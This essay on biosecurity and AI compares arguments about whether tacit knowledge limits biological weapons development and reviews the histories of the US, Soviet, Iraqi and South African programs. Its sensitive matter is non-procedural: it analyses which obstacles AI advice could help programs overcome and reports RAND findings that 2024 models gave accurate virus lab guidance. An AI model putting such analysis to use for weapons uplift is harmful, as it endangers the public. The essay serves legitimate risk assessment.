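When a team splits up, its members keep their personal knowledge, but the communal knowledge tends to disappear. This led Ben Ouagrham-Gormley to change her mind about a policy she had supported. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not go to work for Iran or North Korea. She later concluded that where the important knowledge was communal, these grants could keep a weapons team together and in practice.

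Skill also decays when people stop using it, even in rich and secure organizations. In a roundtable on the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), the historian Alex Spelling recalled one of its examples. In the early 2000s the United States wanted to resume making a material for its Trident missile warheads, but many of the specialists had retired, and the work ran into technical problems and rising costs.

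Moving work to a new place can cause similar trouble. In 2002 virologists at Stony Brook in New York announced that they had made a poliovirus from commercially available materials, and many people feared that terrorists could copy them. Vogel (2013), in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, reports that other people failed to repeat the experiment even with the written protocol and free access to the materials. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that a Belgian researcher spent about a year in the New York laboratory and mastered one difficult part of the work, but could not do it after he went home. In the Soviet program, a factory with full documentation for a weapon still needed the weapon's designers to come in person, and then years of further work.

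Vogel contrasts two ways of judging such risks. Analysts who believe in a "biotech revolution" look at publications, equipment and prices, and expect the threat to grow quickly. Those who believe in "biotech evolution" study how particular teams get a technology to work, and expect slower progress. She cites research finding that successful innovations in commercial biotechnology typically took 35 years to become useful. This figure is a poor guide to how long a weapon would take, because a commercial product must also satisfy regulators and make a profit.

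Management determines whether people can combine what they know. Secret programs keep colleagues from knowing about each other's work, and they tend to promote loyal people over competent ones, as the programs in Iraq and South Africa did.

### What new tools change

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s people have expected each new technology to let untrained people make biological weapons. Her examples are synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. According to George Mason University's summary of the interview, she objects that new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create.

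One of her former students studied the PCR machine, a standard laboratory device for copying DNA, and found that it automated only one step and that people still had to deal with the problems it caused. Scientists who use ready-made kits often ask one another for help, she says, and a fix that worked for a colleague may fail in their own laboratory. Beginners also cannot tell whether the tool failed or they made a mistake.

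She also cites the Soviet atomic bomb project as a case where information gave a strong team little help. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American bomb. By her account, Soviet physicists set aside their own design to save time, but then had to redo the calculations and laboratory work to check the American one. But the information was probably worth more than this suggests, because the physicists knew they were checking a design that others believed in, which makes it easier to persist.

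In the interview, which her university posted in January 2024, she said she could not be sure that nobody would ever use AI to make biological weapons. She wanted analysts to ask who would use it, with what team and in what kind of organization. When the interviewer suggested a machine that could look at cells and tell whether they were healthy, she doubted that a technology could capture such a skill and thought the work would always need a person somewhere. She was more worried about a technology that made living agents behave more predictably, though she said it would not solve every problem. She also agreed that even a 10% improvement from a new tool would be a lot.

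In her later article on de-skilling, which deals with AI more directly, she argues that AI-generated instructions are still explicit knowledge, like any other written protocol. Even error-free instructions would not, in her view, give novices laboratory skill or teach them to adapt the work to local conditions. Experts can use AI to diagnose problems, but they still have to test its answers in a laboratory. She agrees with those who think AI helps trained teams more than novices, but doubts that it helps anyone very much.

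In *AI and bio threat assessments*, an essay written after July 2025, Vogel says AI could become a concern for weapons development, "but that possibility remains distant". She does not say what would bring it closer. Most of the essay is about using AI to detect weapons programs. She argues that AI is not useful for evaluating the tacit side of weapons work, because it needs recorded data. This limits how well AI can assess a weapons program but does not settle how much it could help one.

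AI might also make organisation less important by reducing the number of people a program needs. The interviewer raised this possibility, which may be the best objection to the argument that management limits these programs. A team of forty contains 780 pairs of colleagues who might need to share something, while a team of twenty contains 190. If AI let a program halve its staff, about three-quarters of those pairs would disappear, along with many of the secrets and handovers that cause problems. The remaining staff would still need the practical skills of the people they replaced, so AI would help most where the work consists of reading, calculation and planning.

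### The reply from Brent and McKelvey

Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 31, 2025) that people have greatly overstated the importance of tacit knowledge. They write that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge and inadequate benchmarks "may create a false sense of security". An earlier version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, also says that the benchmarks overlook AI's help to skilled people as well as to novices.

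Their argument has four main steps:

1. Once someone has put tacit knowledge into words, it is no longer tacit.
2. What people call tacit knowledge can be broken down into separate abilities, many of which a language model can describe. Brent and McKelvey call these "elements of success".
3. Determined people without formal training have completed difficult technical projects. Their main example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011.
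4. In their conversations with three AI models from 2024, the models gave accurate guidance on a laboratory task involving a virus.

Brent and McKelvey conclude that AI can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They want benchmarks that test whether models can help with each element of success, though they warn in the earlier version of their paper that it may already be too late for such tests to make a difference. They also support limits on who can use the most powerful models, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post.

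The bomber's case is useful because it covers a whole project, from the first idea to the attack. He learned from online sources, chose between alternatives and kept going when things went wrong. This is strong evidence that a person can acquire practical skill without a teacher. It doesn't show that the skill was unnecessary, since he spent much of his time acquiring it. One success also doesn't show how often such people succeed, because those who give up rarely leave a record.

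The two sides also disagree about whether a bomb is a fair comparison. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* reports that Brent and McKelvey consider the bomber's chemistry more complex than the laboratory work needed for animal viruses. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks living organisms are especially difficult to work with because they change and respond to their surroundings in ways that chemicals do not. Both views could be right, since the chemistry could be more complex and the organisms less predictable.

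The conversations with AI models tested the quality of the guidance, not whether a novice could follow it. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so there is now less reason to doubt that they can put much practical advice into words. But in the large laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, novices who had such advice gained little.

### Two claims that people often combine

The history of weapons programs is evidence that tacit knowledge matters, but it is hardly evidence that AI cannot supply that knowledge, because none of the programs in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book had modern AI.

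Definitions cause some of the confusion. If knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone puts it into words, a chatbot can never supply tacit knowledge. The useful question is how much of their unwritten knowledge experienced people could have written down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can explain some of it when they work side by side. She objects to treating all tacit knowledge as laboratory tips, because that leaves out unconscious skill and the knowledge that only a team has.

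AI could also help without putting the skill into words, by pointing out mistakes in a video of someone's work or by controlling a robot that does the work instead. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, considers tacit knowledge a real barrier today. Yet even the most skeptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected that AI-guided laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer. For now, she writes, automated laboratories are built for particular projects, and experts have to calibrate them for each new one. That gives states an advantage, because they have such experts.

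The first claim is disputed too. A reader with laboratory experience replied that Olvera exaggerated how much skill ordinary procedures take, and that a first-year student would know much of what she described. Jia, Bostock and Mak take a similar position.

The answers to the two claims have a surprising effect on uplift:

| | AI can supply much of the missing skill | AI cannot supply it |
|---|---|---|
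| Tacit knowledge is a major barrier | AI could give large uplift to people who lack the skill | AI gives them little uplift |
| Tacit knowledge is a minor barrier | AI adds little, since the skill was easy to acquire anyway | AI adds little, for the same reason |

AI can therefore remove a large barrier only if one already existed. The Norwegian bomber needed no AI, and a similar person today might succeed with a search engine. His case suggests that the danger was already greater than many people thought, but it does not show that AI has increased it. AI would matter more for people who would otherwise have given up, and Righetti's estimates suggest that most people who try are in this group.

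### How far the evidence reaches

The two sides have studied different things.

| | Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel | Brent and McKelvey |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Five weapons programs and several civilian research projects | One bomber, written accounts of virus work and conversations with AI models |
| Who did the work | Mostly teams | A persistent individual, or a user whom a model might guide |
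| Role of AI | None in the historical programs | Guidance from three chatbots released in 2024 |
| Main gap | What a capable team could do with modern AI | Whether guidance leads to a weapon, especially after the laboratory stage |

They also have different standards of success. In the 2016 roundtable, the political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that the book never clearly defines success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, the American and Soviet programs succeeded, while those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo failed.

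But Hymans pointed out that the main task of South Africa's program was to make assassination weapons, which it did. Cross and Carus found that most state programs since the Second World War have also been interested in assassination. The history in *Barriers to Bioweapons* is therefore a better guide to how hard it is to make mass-casualty weapons than to what most of these programs wanted.

It is also hard to tell which obstacles mattered most. The book explains the results of five programs with three groups of internal factors, such as management style, and five external ones, such as foreign help, according to another reviewer, Philip Egert. Hymans asked how such a badly organized Soviet program achieved anything, and suggested that its size partly protected scientists from Moscow's interference. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, and that some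 directors worked around the system. She added that South Africa's program was completely free from political control, and that its director used this freedom for personal gain. Her explanation is plausible, but five cases cannot show how much better a program would do if it fixed only one of its problems.

Alexander Montgomery, also in the roundtable, noted that the Soviet program had too many problems to be a good test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how much AI would help. A program that wasted its scientists' knowledge might well waste a model's advice, but a better-run program might not. The podcast interviewer shared this worry and asked what would happen if the next program had a good manager.

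Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the roundtable that biological weapons are "not unfeasible", and that what is unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another. She also says that any assessment should consider what people already know. Someone with no training has the most to learn, a civilian biologist has less, and a former weapons scientist may only need to recover old skills.

This makes her argument stronger for terrorist groups and new state programs than for established ones. A new group cannot become an experienced team by reading better instructions. An established program may already have the tacit knowledge to use those instructions, so a lack of it is no longer a good reason to expect AI to be useless. Poor management, or a bottleneck that advice does not affect, could still prevent the program from benefiting. Brent and McKelvey's evidence does not settle whether AI would help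 such a program, because making a virus in a laboratory is only part of what a state program has to do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends observing scientists who use AI in real experiments, to see what they can do with it and where they get stuck.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, a company that trusts too much in tacit knowledge as a barrier could release a dangerous model. Exaggerating how easy these weapons are to make can also do harm. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars on defenses against biological terrorism after 2001, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers largely a response to a misjudged threat. Egert also cites her account of how al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons. Its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had noticed them because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

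## What the American and Soviet programs solved with trained staff and what stayed hard

The United States and the Soviet Union ran the two largest biological weapons programs, and both could hire or train almost any scientist they needed. Another rich state with trained staff could probably solve the problems that these two solved quickly. The problems they still had after decades required something besides trained staff, and AI would have to provide some of that to be much help to an established program.

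*Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Nolan, 2015) dates the American biological weapons program's first feasibility studies to 1941 and its offensive work to the autumn of 1943, when the first research buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland were ready. President Richard Nixon ended the program in 1969. The Soviet program began with a secret decree in 1928, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), and lasted until President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop in 1992. Until about 1972 it relied on pathogens found in nature. After that it also tried to improve them with genetic engineering, and it became far larger. It had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 employees, according to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025).

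| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 1943–1969 | 1928–1992 |
| Estimated cost | $700 million | $35 billion |
| Staff | Scientists from universities such as MIT, Harvard and Cornell, with no weapons experience | About 65,000 people in the second phase |
| Organization | One central site, with about a dozen agencies sharing the decisions | 40–50 facilities under several ministries, strictly separated |
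| Result | A small arsenal with half a dozen agents, which did not meet military needs | Weapons based on nine agents by the early 1970s, and disputed results after that |

On these estimates, which are rough and ignore inflation, the Soviet program cost fifty times as much as the American one. According to Smithson, a single five-year plan that Mikhail Gorbachev approved in 1987 was worth a billion dollars. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out, in the roundtable that Eden and colleagues published, that by the 1960s the Soviet Union had achieved only about as much as the United States, despite a 20-year head start. The head start was closer to 15 years, counting from the 1928 decree to autumn 1943. The comparison is a little unfair to the Soviet scientists, because they lived through purges, a German invasion and a ban on genetics in those decades, and the Soviet Union probably spent most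 of the money later.

### What trained staff settled

Both programs mastered the laboratory research. Both also built several types of bomb and tested them in chambers and outdoors.

Soviet scientists could also take a biological product to mass use. Zilinskas describes a livestock vaccine from the military's main biological institute. About 38 million animals received it in 1947 and 140 million in 1960, and annual deaths from the disease fell from 30,500 to 3,500 over those years. The same institutes often did both offensive and defensive work, so this is good evidence that Soviet staff could manage routine production. But they could soon learn whether the vaccine worked from its use in millions of animals, which they could not do with a secret weapon.

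Even excellent scientists needed years to learn weapons work. In her interview with Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the early years of Vector, a Soviet virus institute that opened near Novosibirsk in the 1970s. Its first staff were leading virologists from the area, but none had worked on weapons. They spent about five years on experiments meant mainly to teach them the work, even though they had experienced weapons scientists from another institute to train them. The Americans had nobody to train them, and veterans of their program told her that about two decades passed before they felt they knew enough. She also cites research on nuclear weapons which found that a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a weapons physicist.

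The Vector figure is the time a new institute needed to become useful, while the American figure is the time people needed to feel confident, as they remembered it decades later. The difference between the two therefore does not show that good trainers save fifteen years. But if the American veterans were right, the program's staff became confident in their work only around 1963, six years before Nixon closed the program.

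Safe handling was harder to solve. In 1937 the deputy director of the Red Army's biological institute unknowingly infected himself during a vaccine experiment and traveled to Moscow to report on his progress. He and two other people died, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island. In 1971 a pathogen escaped during an outdoor test and caused a small outbreak in an Aral Sea port. A leak at Sverdlovsk killed about 70 people in 1979. Training made accidents rare enough for the work to continue, but a serious accident could still close a site and delay the work by years.

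A government can also get staff in ways that no terrorist group can. Stalin's purges of the late 1930s removed many Soviet microbiologists, including the founder of the weapons program. The secret police arrested others partly to get their expertise cheaply, and put them to work in prison laboratories. Some stayed on willingly after their release. The program survived, which suggests that a large state can lose much of its talent and still keep a program going, though probably a worse one.

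### What went on taking years

Most of the difficulties came after the laboratory stage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book reports repeated delays and failures in scaling up production in both countries. Each increase in quantity brought new problems, so work kept going back and forth between the people who had developed a product and those who had to manufacture it. Drug companies face the same difficulty, but their researchers and engineers can contact each other directly. Soviet planners deliberately left out such links between institutes to limit how much anyone knew.

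The American program never solved stabilization and reliability to the satisfaction of the armed forces. Philip Egert writes in the roundtable that after 25 years the United States had everything it needed for research, production and testing, but no weapon that suited its military doctrine. He adds that the program and the doctrine may have been mismatched from the beginning. If so, better science would not have helped much, because the scientists were working toward something the military had no use for.

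Jacques Hymans notes in the same roundtable that armies also need a weapon that acts quickly and predictably and spares friendly troops. He takes the book's evidence to imply that a weapon of mass death may be easier to make than one an army would want. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a deadly agent is not yet a weapon, because someone still has to produce it, load it and test how it behaves. A terrorist group that does not care whom it kills can accept a weapon that a general would reject, but it still has to do some of the work that took the superpowers longest.

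Outdoor testing was slow for political as well as physical reasons. The Soviet military sent its first expedition of about a hundred people to Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea in 1936, according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999). The expedition left in the autumn of 1937, after the police had arrested its leader and other specialists. The government did not decide to resume testing there until 1952, and the new test site opened in 1954. The program therefore went about seventeen years without its best test site, a much longer gap than the biology required. Later the sea began to dry up, making supplies more expensive and threatening to join the island to the mainland.

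Switching agents could also undo years of work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that experience with one agent is of little use with another, even a related one, so a team that switches has to relearn much of the work. A large program can run several teams, but a small one that switches after each failure may never gain enough experience with any agent to become good at working with it.

### Open laboratories and closed compartments

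Nolan writes that the American program let its scientists exchange ideas widely and routinely, including with academics and people outside their specialties. In its early years, though, the program was so secretive that it had some of the problems the Soviet program had later. Its scientists worked better after it changed its rules, so the contrast between the two countries is not only one between democracy and dictatorship.

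The American program connected research, production and testing better than the Soviet program did. Its main weakness was the lack of unified leadership in Washington. About a dozen agencies took part in decisions, the program went through several reorganizations, and political leaders rarely gave it high priority. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares it with the Manhattan Project, where General Leslie Groves kept politicians informed and protected the scientists' funding. The biological program had no such person, and its projects stopped and started as political support came and went.

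The Soviet program had the opposite problem for most of its second phase. Its leaders gave it money and priority but kept its scientists apart. Smithson describes four levels of secrecy. At the first, new recruits learned only their own research task and were told not to talk with scientists in neighboring laboratories. At the second, officials told them that the work was a defense against an aggressive American program. They learned at the third level that it was offensive, and at the fourth they heard about particular weapons and some of the connections between them. Few people knew everything that went on in their own institute.

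The Soviet program was also divided among several agencies. The Ministry of Defense had its own institutes and funded Biopreparat, which was nominally civilian. The ministries of agriculture and health and the Academy of Sciences had institutes too. Services and scientists competed for resources. Soviet factories routinely falsified their records to meet unrealistic five-year targets, and Nolan reports that some weapons scientists also falsified results. Others carried out orders they knew would fail.

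Nolan adds that measurable success improved when the government occasionally relaxed the rules and let scientists communicate more openly. This is probably the best evidence that the compartments did real damage, since the staff and the country stayed the same. But the comparison isn't clean, because the government relaxed the rules when it urgently wanted a particular innovation or more production, and it may have sent more money and better people at the same time.

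The Soviet program also depended on patrons. Zilinskas cites a Biopreparat scientist who said that the program was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good connections in the Communist Party, did the most to revive it. He feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind and, by one account, said that the party would pay for one weapon but not for ten medicines. Zilinskas says the remark may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists also thought that Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons and wanted money and influence for his field. Some of what looks like a wasteful weapons program may therefore have been a fairly successful attempt to rebuild Soviet biology.

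Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, finds that small programs faced the same constraints as giant ones, and that secrecy made those constraints worse.

### The move from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk

Moving work from one place to another caused long delays and repeated failures in both countries. The best-documented case followed the accident of 1979, when the Soviet authorities closed the Sverdlovsk plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Bozheyeva and colleagues give the main dates:

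- 1979: the leak stops production at Sverdlovsk.
- 1982: construction begins at Stepnogorsk.
- 1984–1987: core specialists and equipment move from Sverdlovsk.
- 1988: the team at Stepnogorsk completes its version of the weapon material.

The new plant had almost every advantage. It stood beside a civilian biotechnology factory that supplied power, heat and qualified people. Its managers recruited some of the best biotechnologists in Russia and arranged special courses at leading institutes for new employees. The staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991, including a hundred researchers.

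Soviet authorities spent three years moving specialists to Kazakhstan, which suggests that sending documents alone would not have been enough. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel studied a former production plant in Kazakhstan and likewise concluded that success took more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure.

The case does not show how much of the delay was due to missing skill. Nine years passed between the accident and the finished product, but for about three of them there was no building site. The four years after the first specialists arrived are a better measure, though the team spent them doing more than copying old work, since the product was reportedly more potent than anything the Soviet Union had made before. Nobody tried to move production without the specialists, and managers might have sent them even if the documents had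 been nearly sufficient, because Sverdlovsk had stopped production and they were available. The safest conclusion is that a superpower with the recipe, the money and the original experts still needed about four years to get a new plant to produce what it wanted.

### Where the accounts disagree

Even the date when Stepnogorsk completed the production process is uncertain. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the roundtable it was the early 1980s, but Bozheyeva and colleagues give 1988, as does NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*. The later date is more plausible, since construction began only in 1982 and the core specialists started to arrive in 1984.

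Accounts also differ on how much the Soviet Union produced. In her introduction to the roundtable, Lynn Eden repeats a newspaper report of a defector's warnings that the country made enormous amounts even after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. NTI says that Stepnogorsk never reached full production. Both could be true, because Sverdlovsk was still producing in the 1970s. But estimates of what a plant could have made in wartime are easily confused with what it did make, and Stepnogorsk was one of several plants that the government kept in reserve for wartime.

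The most important disagreement is about genetic engineering, the main purpose of the Soviet program's last twenty years. Smithson relies heavily on insiders, including Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who later wrote a memoir about the program. She reports many laboratory successes, though she hedges some of them with "apparently" or "may have". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the program never produced a weapon based on an engineered agent, despite its vast resources. Both can be right, because modifying an organism in a laboratory is only the beginning of making a weapon. If they are, the Soviet program succeeded at the research but stalled at the later stages.

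These disputes are hard to settle. Zilinskas writes that all the official documents of the time remain secret and that nobody from the military side has spoken openly about offensive work. Outsiders have learned what they know mostly from Biopreparat employees, whose clearances were too low for them to learn how leaders made decisions. These employees got some of their information about other institutes from military scientists who talked while they worked together or relaxed afterward.

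Later scholarship depends on many of the same people. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote the standard history of the program, and *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists, says that insiders' revelations inform their analysis. Smithson interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book also draws on interviews. A scientist explaining an old failure may prefer blaming secrecy and party officials to admitting his own mistakes, and a defector may have reasons to exaggerate the program's success. The historical record is therefore more reliable on how people worked, which many of them experienced directly, than on how close the program came to its goals.

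### Four kinds of obstacle

The difficulties of the two programs fall into four groups, and AI advice could in principle do much more about some than about others.

| Obstacle | Example | What helped at the time | Could AI advice reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Soviet microbiologists did not understand modern genetics | Foreign research and new institutes | Mostly, if someone has published it |
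| Missing practice | Vector's virologists needed five years to learn weapons work | Experienced trainers and repetition | Partly |
| Poor organization | Soviet scientists could not talk to neighboring laboratories | Occasional relaxation of the rules | Only if leaders allow it |
| Slow physical testing | Storage and outdoor trials | Time, staff and test sites | It could save some tests but not speed up the rest |

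Missing information is the easiest problem for AI to solve. From the 1930s until 1964, Stalin and then Khrushchev supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biologists could not openly study it. As a result, most Soviet microbiologists of the early 1970s did not know how to use the new genetic techniques. A modern language model could have taught them a great deal in a few months. But the knowledge was already available in foreign journals, and a government that bans a science could also ban a model that explains it.

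Leaders may also refuse to believe good information. Nixon publicly ended the American program, and in 1972 Soviet officials visited a former weapons laboratory that was about to become a cancer research center. They complained that the visit was superficial, and the KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons.

Some of the missing information did not exist anywhere. In 1943 the Americans could not look up how to build a biological weapon, because hardly anyone had done it, and those few kept it secret. A model can suggest answers to a question nobody has settled, but someone then has to test them, so the obstacle is no longer missing information.

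Practice is harder to replace. Revill and Jefferson (2014) argue that information technology had already partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. AI probably has some effect on it too. A model could answer a trainee's questions at any hour and suggest why an experiment had failed, but the trainee would still have to repeat the work until it succeeded. An established program already has experienced people to teach its trainees, so it would gain less from this help than a new program like the American one in 1943.

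Better advice would have done little to fix the Soviet program's organizational problems. Many scientists already knew they should be talking to their colleagues, but the security services would not let them. An AI model with access to every institute's records might have reduced the harm from this secrecy by matching a problem in one laboratory with a solution in another, without the scientists ever meeting. But the security services would have had to accept a single system that held all the secrets they had worked to keep apart, and false reports from frightened directors would have made its answers worse. Better advice would have helped the Americans even less, because their projects suffered from having nobody powerful to defend their budget.

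Advice helps least with physical testing. AI could help a team choose which tests to run and interpret the results, so that it needed fewer of them, but it could not make a storage trial or a season of outdoor tests pass faster. Some delays that look like slow testing had other causes, though. The Soviet program went seventeen years without the island test site mainly because of Stalin's police and the war.

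When the Soviet program moved to Stepnogorsk, the new staff lacked information and practice, the program had scattered its experts across a huge country, and the new production line needed testing. Nobody has worked out how much of the four years each problem took. A good AI model might have saved a year or more if most of that time went into learning what the people from Sverdlovsk could have explained in writing, but perhaps only a few weeks if most of it went into trial runs.

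## What secrecy and small size cost Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet Union could absorb much of the waste that secrecy caused because it had tens of thousands of staff and decades to work. A small program has less room for waste. If it hires only people the security service trusts, a staff of a hundred may include nobody who knows a subject the program needs. Its scientists cannot describe their work to colleagues elsewhere, its buyers have to explain their orders to suppliers, and a large outdoor test may attract attention. Dividing the staff into teams that know nothing of each other protects the secret, but this is harder with so few people.

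Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo all worked under these limits, with very different results.

| | Iraq, chemical | Iraq, biological | South Africa's Project Coast | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1971–1991, on a large scale from 1981 | 1974–1978 and 1985–1991 | 1981–1993 | About 1990–1995 |
| Reported spending | No comparable figure | $80 million in the last five years | $30 million | $60 million, perhaps $10 million of it on biological weapons |
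| In charge | Military industries, with orders from the defense ministry | Intelligence service, later the military industries | One military doctor, under a military committee | The cult's leader and a few graduates |
| Result | Used in war from 1983 | Unreliable weapons, ready in January 1991 and never used | Assassination weapons | Deadly chemical attacks and failed biological ones |

### Iraq's chemical weapons

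Outsiders know Iraq's programs unusually well, because after the 1991 Gulf War the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search sites, question staff and copy records. UNMOVIC, the second of the two UN commissions that did this work, published a good overview, *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). Many of its figures are Iraq's own estimates, some from memory, because Iraq had destroyed weapons and documents before the inspectors could see them.

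Iraq's Chemical Corps opened a small laboratory in 1971, where its staff gained practice. An institute under the intelligence services took over in 1974 and began building larger plants, but the government closed it in 1978. The large program began in 1981, when Iraq was at war with Iran and faced defeat by a much bigger army. Iraqi forces were using chemical weapons regularly by 1983. According to Iraq, they had used more than 101,000 chemical munitions by 1991.

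Iraq moved this fast partly because it used foreign help. It disguised the program's purpose, but the organization in charge could still hire foreign companies, borrow money, consult foreign experts and train its own scientists. Foreign firms designed and built much of the main complex. Iraq had also been sending many students abroad for advanced degrees since the mid-1970s. People who joined its military industries were exempt from regular military service during the war, a benefit few other employers could offer young engineers. Iraqi chemists learned the basics from foreign training and published work, and the rest by experiment.

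Iraq's chemical weapons were of poor quality. UNMOVIC reports that during the war Iraq never made any good enough to store as a reserve, though this mattered little as long as the army needed them immediately. When the war ended in 1988, the program turned to improving quality and storage life. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of UNMOVIC's full compendium, says that most of the program's 1990 output was still no better than its 1988 output, but that Iraq might have overcome some of these problems in another year or so.

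The presence of foreigners at the main complex also exposed its purpose, and governments then introduced trade controls that hampered the program. Iraq still tried to hide part of the work from inspectors. It first declared that it had studied one nerve agent only in the laboratory, but admitted in 1996 that it had produced the agent.

### Iraq's biological weapons

Iraq kept its biological program more secret than any of its other weapons programs. The first attempt ended in 1978, when the government closed the institute responsible, citing poor results. In 1983 the head of the chemical program proposed trying again, but little happened until 1985, when a small group started work at the chemical complex. Its leader had only just finished a doctorate in Britain. In 1987 the group moved to a research center of the intelligence service, under Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, and grew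 quickly. Smithson estimates that about 500 people worked on the program, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book gives a figure of about a hundred.

By the mid-1980s, Smithson writes, Iraq's program cared more about recruits' loyalty to the ruling Ba'ath Party than about their grades or technical skill. Scientists also pitched pet projects to officials who may not have understood them. One of the three substances Iraq put into weapons could take decades to harm anyone, which bewildered the inspectors. If more scientists had known about the plan to use it, one might have objected, although objecting was dangerous in Saddam's Iraq.

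The secrecy extended to the armed forces. In 1988, three years after Iraq had resumed work on biological weapons, its defense ministry recommended that the country begin studying them. UNMOVIC concludes that the ministry clearly did not know about the existing work. Iraq later said that officers from the chemical corps had provided the necessary military knowledge. But Smithson finds it unclear whether Iraq ever had a doctrine for using biological weapons, and she thinks the troops who handled them in 1991 may have mistaken them for chemical weapons.

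Because its chemical complex had been exposed, Iraq used no foreign contractors when it built its main biological plant in 1988. Construction took less than a year, but equipping the plant was harder. Foreign suppliers could not get export licenses for the large equipment Iraq wanted, so Iraq moved older equipment from civilian plants. This difficulty arose partly because the program was forbidden, and a supplier who knew the equipment's real purpose would have been even less likely to get a license.

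Iraq told the inspectors that, for security reasons, it had sought no foreign help with biological weapons and had built its experience step by step without a master plan. That may not be the whole truth, since Smithson cites a CIA report that foreign scientists went to Iraq in the late 1980s to assist the program. She also writes that two of the program's employees attended a British scientific conference in 1988, hoping to meet people from Britain's biodefense institute. Iraq evidently wanted outside advice, but the need for secrecy limited how much it could seek.

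After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel ordered a crash program. By mid-January 1991 Iraq had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads, all adapted from its chemical weapons. The bombs and warheads would probably have worked badly, and the program's lead scientist knew that their contents would not keep for long. The UN inspectors later judged that Iraq had still been years from an effective means of delivery. The commander of Iraq's missile force thought the warheads were good for terror but had no military use.

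Iraq began field trials in 1988, so secrecy does not seem to have stopped it from testing. Haste probably hurt the program more. When the war began, the program had spent only five months turning its work into weapons, and tests of new delivery systems were still giving mixed results.

Secrecy did protect the main plant. Coalition aircraft never bombed it, because Western intelligence had not identified it. The UN team that first inspected it, in September 1991, called it "highly suspicious" in one report, but wrote in the summary of another that there was "absolutely no evidence" of weapons work. Iraq gave up the truth slowly:

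- April 1991: Iraq declares that it has no biological weapons program.
- August 1991: it admits to military research.
- July 1995: it admits that it produced biological agents in bulk.
- August 1995: Kamel defects to Jordan, and Iraq admits that it had filled weapons.

Iraq gained little from these four years of deception. Saddam had ordered the biological weapons destroyed in 1991 so that inspectors would not find them, and UNMOVIC found no evidence that the work resumed. In 1996 Iraq also had to destroy the plant under UN supervision, and so lost the means to make more weapons.

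### Why the chemical program got further

The large chemical program took about two years to get weapons into regular use. The biological program took more than five years to produce weapons that probably would not have worked well. The chemical program had many advantages besides less secrecy, so secrecy alone may not explain the difference. A desperate army wanted its weapons, the military industries gave it top priority, and it could build on years of earlier laboratory work. Its staff could also learn from the war how well the weapons worked, while the biological team had only trials. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that living organisms are especially unpredictable, the biological team also had the harder job.

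The specific losses are better evidence than the overall comparison. Because of secrecy, Iraq did without the foreign builders who had helped it so much with chemical weapons, and its defense ministry could not prepare for a weapon it didn't know about. Nobody can say how many years this delayed the program, and Iraq might have failed to build a reliable biological weapon by 1991 even without secrecy.

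### Project Coast

South Africa's Project Coast had more modest goals, none of which required a weapon that could kill thousands. *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995* (Gould, 2006) describes a military program meant to provide new irritating and incapacitating agents for use at home and abroad, covert weapons for assassinating opponents of apartheid, and protective equipment for South African troops in Angola.

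Goals like these make secrecy much easier. A weapon for killing one person needs no large plant and no trained army units, and the people who order it may accept a method that sometimes fails. Project Coast did produce such weapons. Most state programs since the Second World War have included an interest in them, so Project Coast may be a better guide to the typical secret program than Iraq's program.

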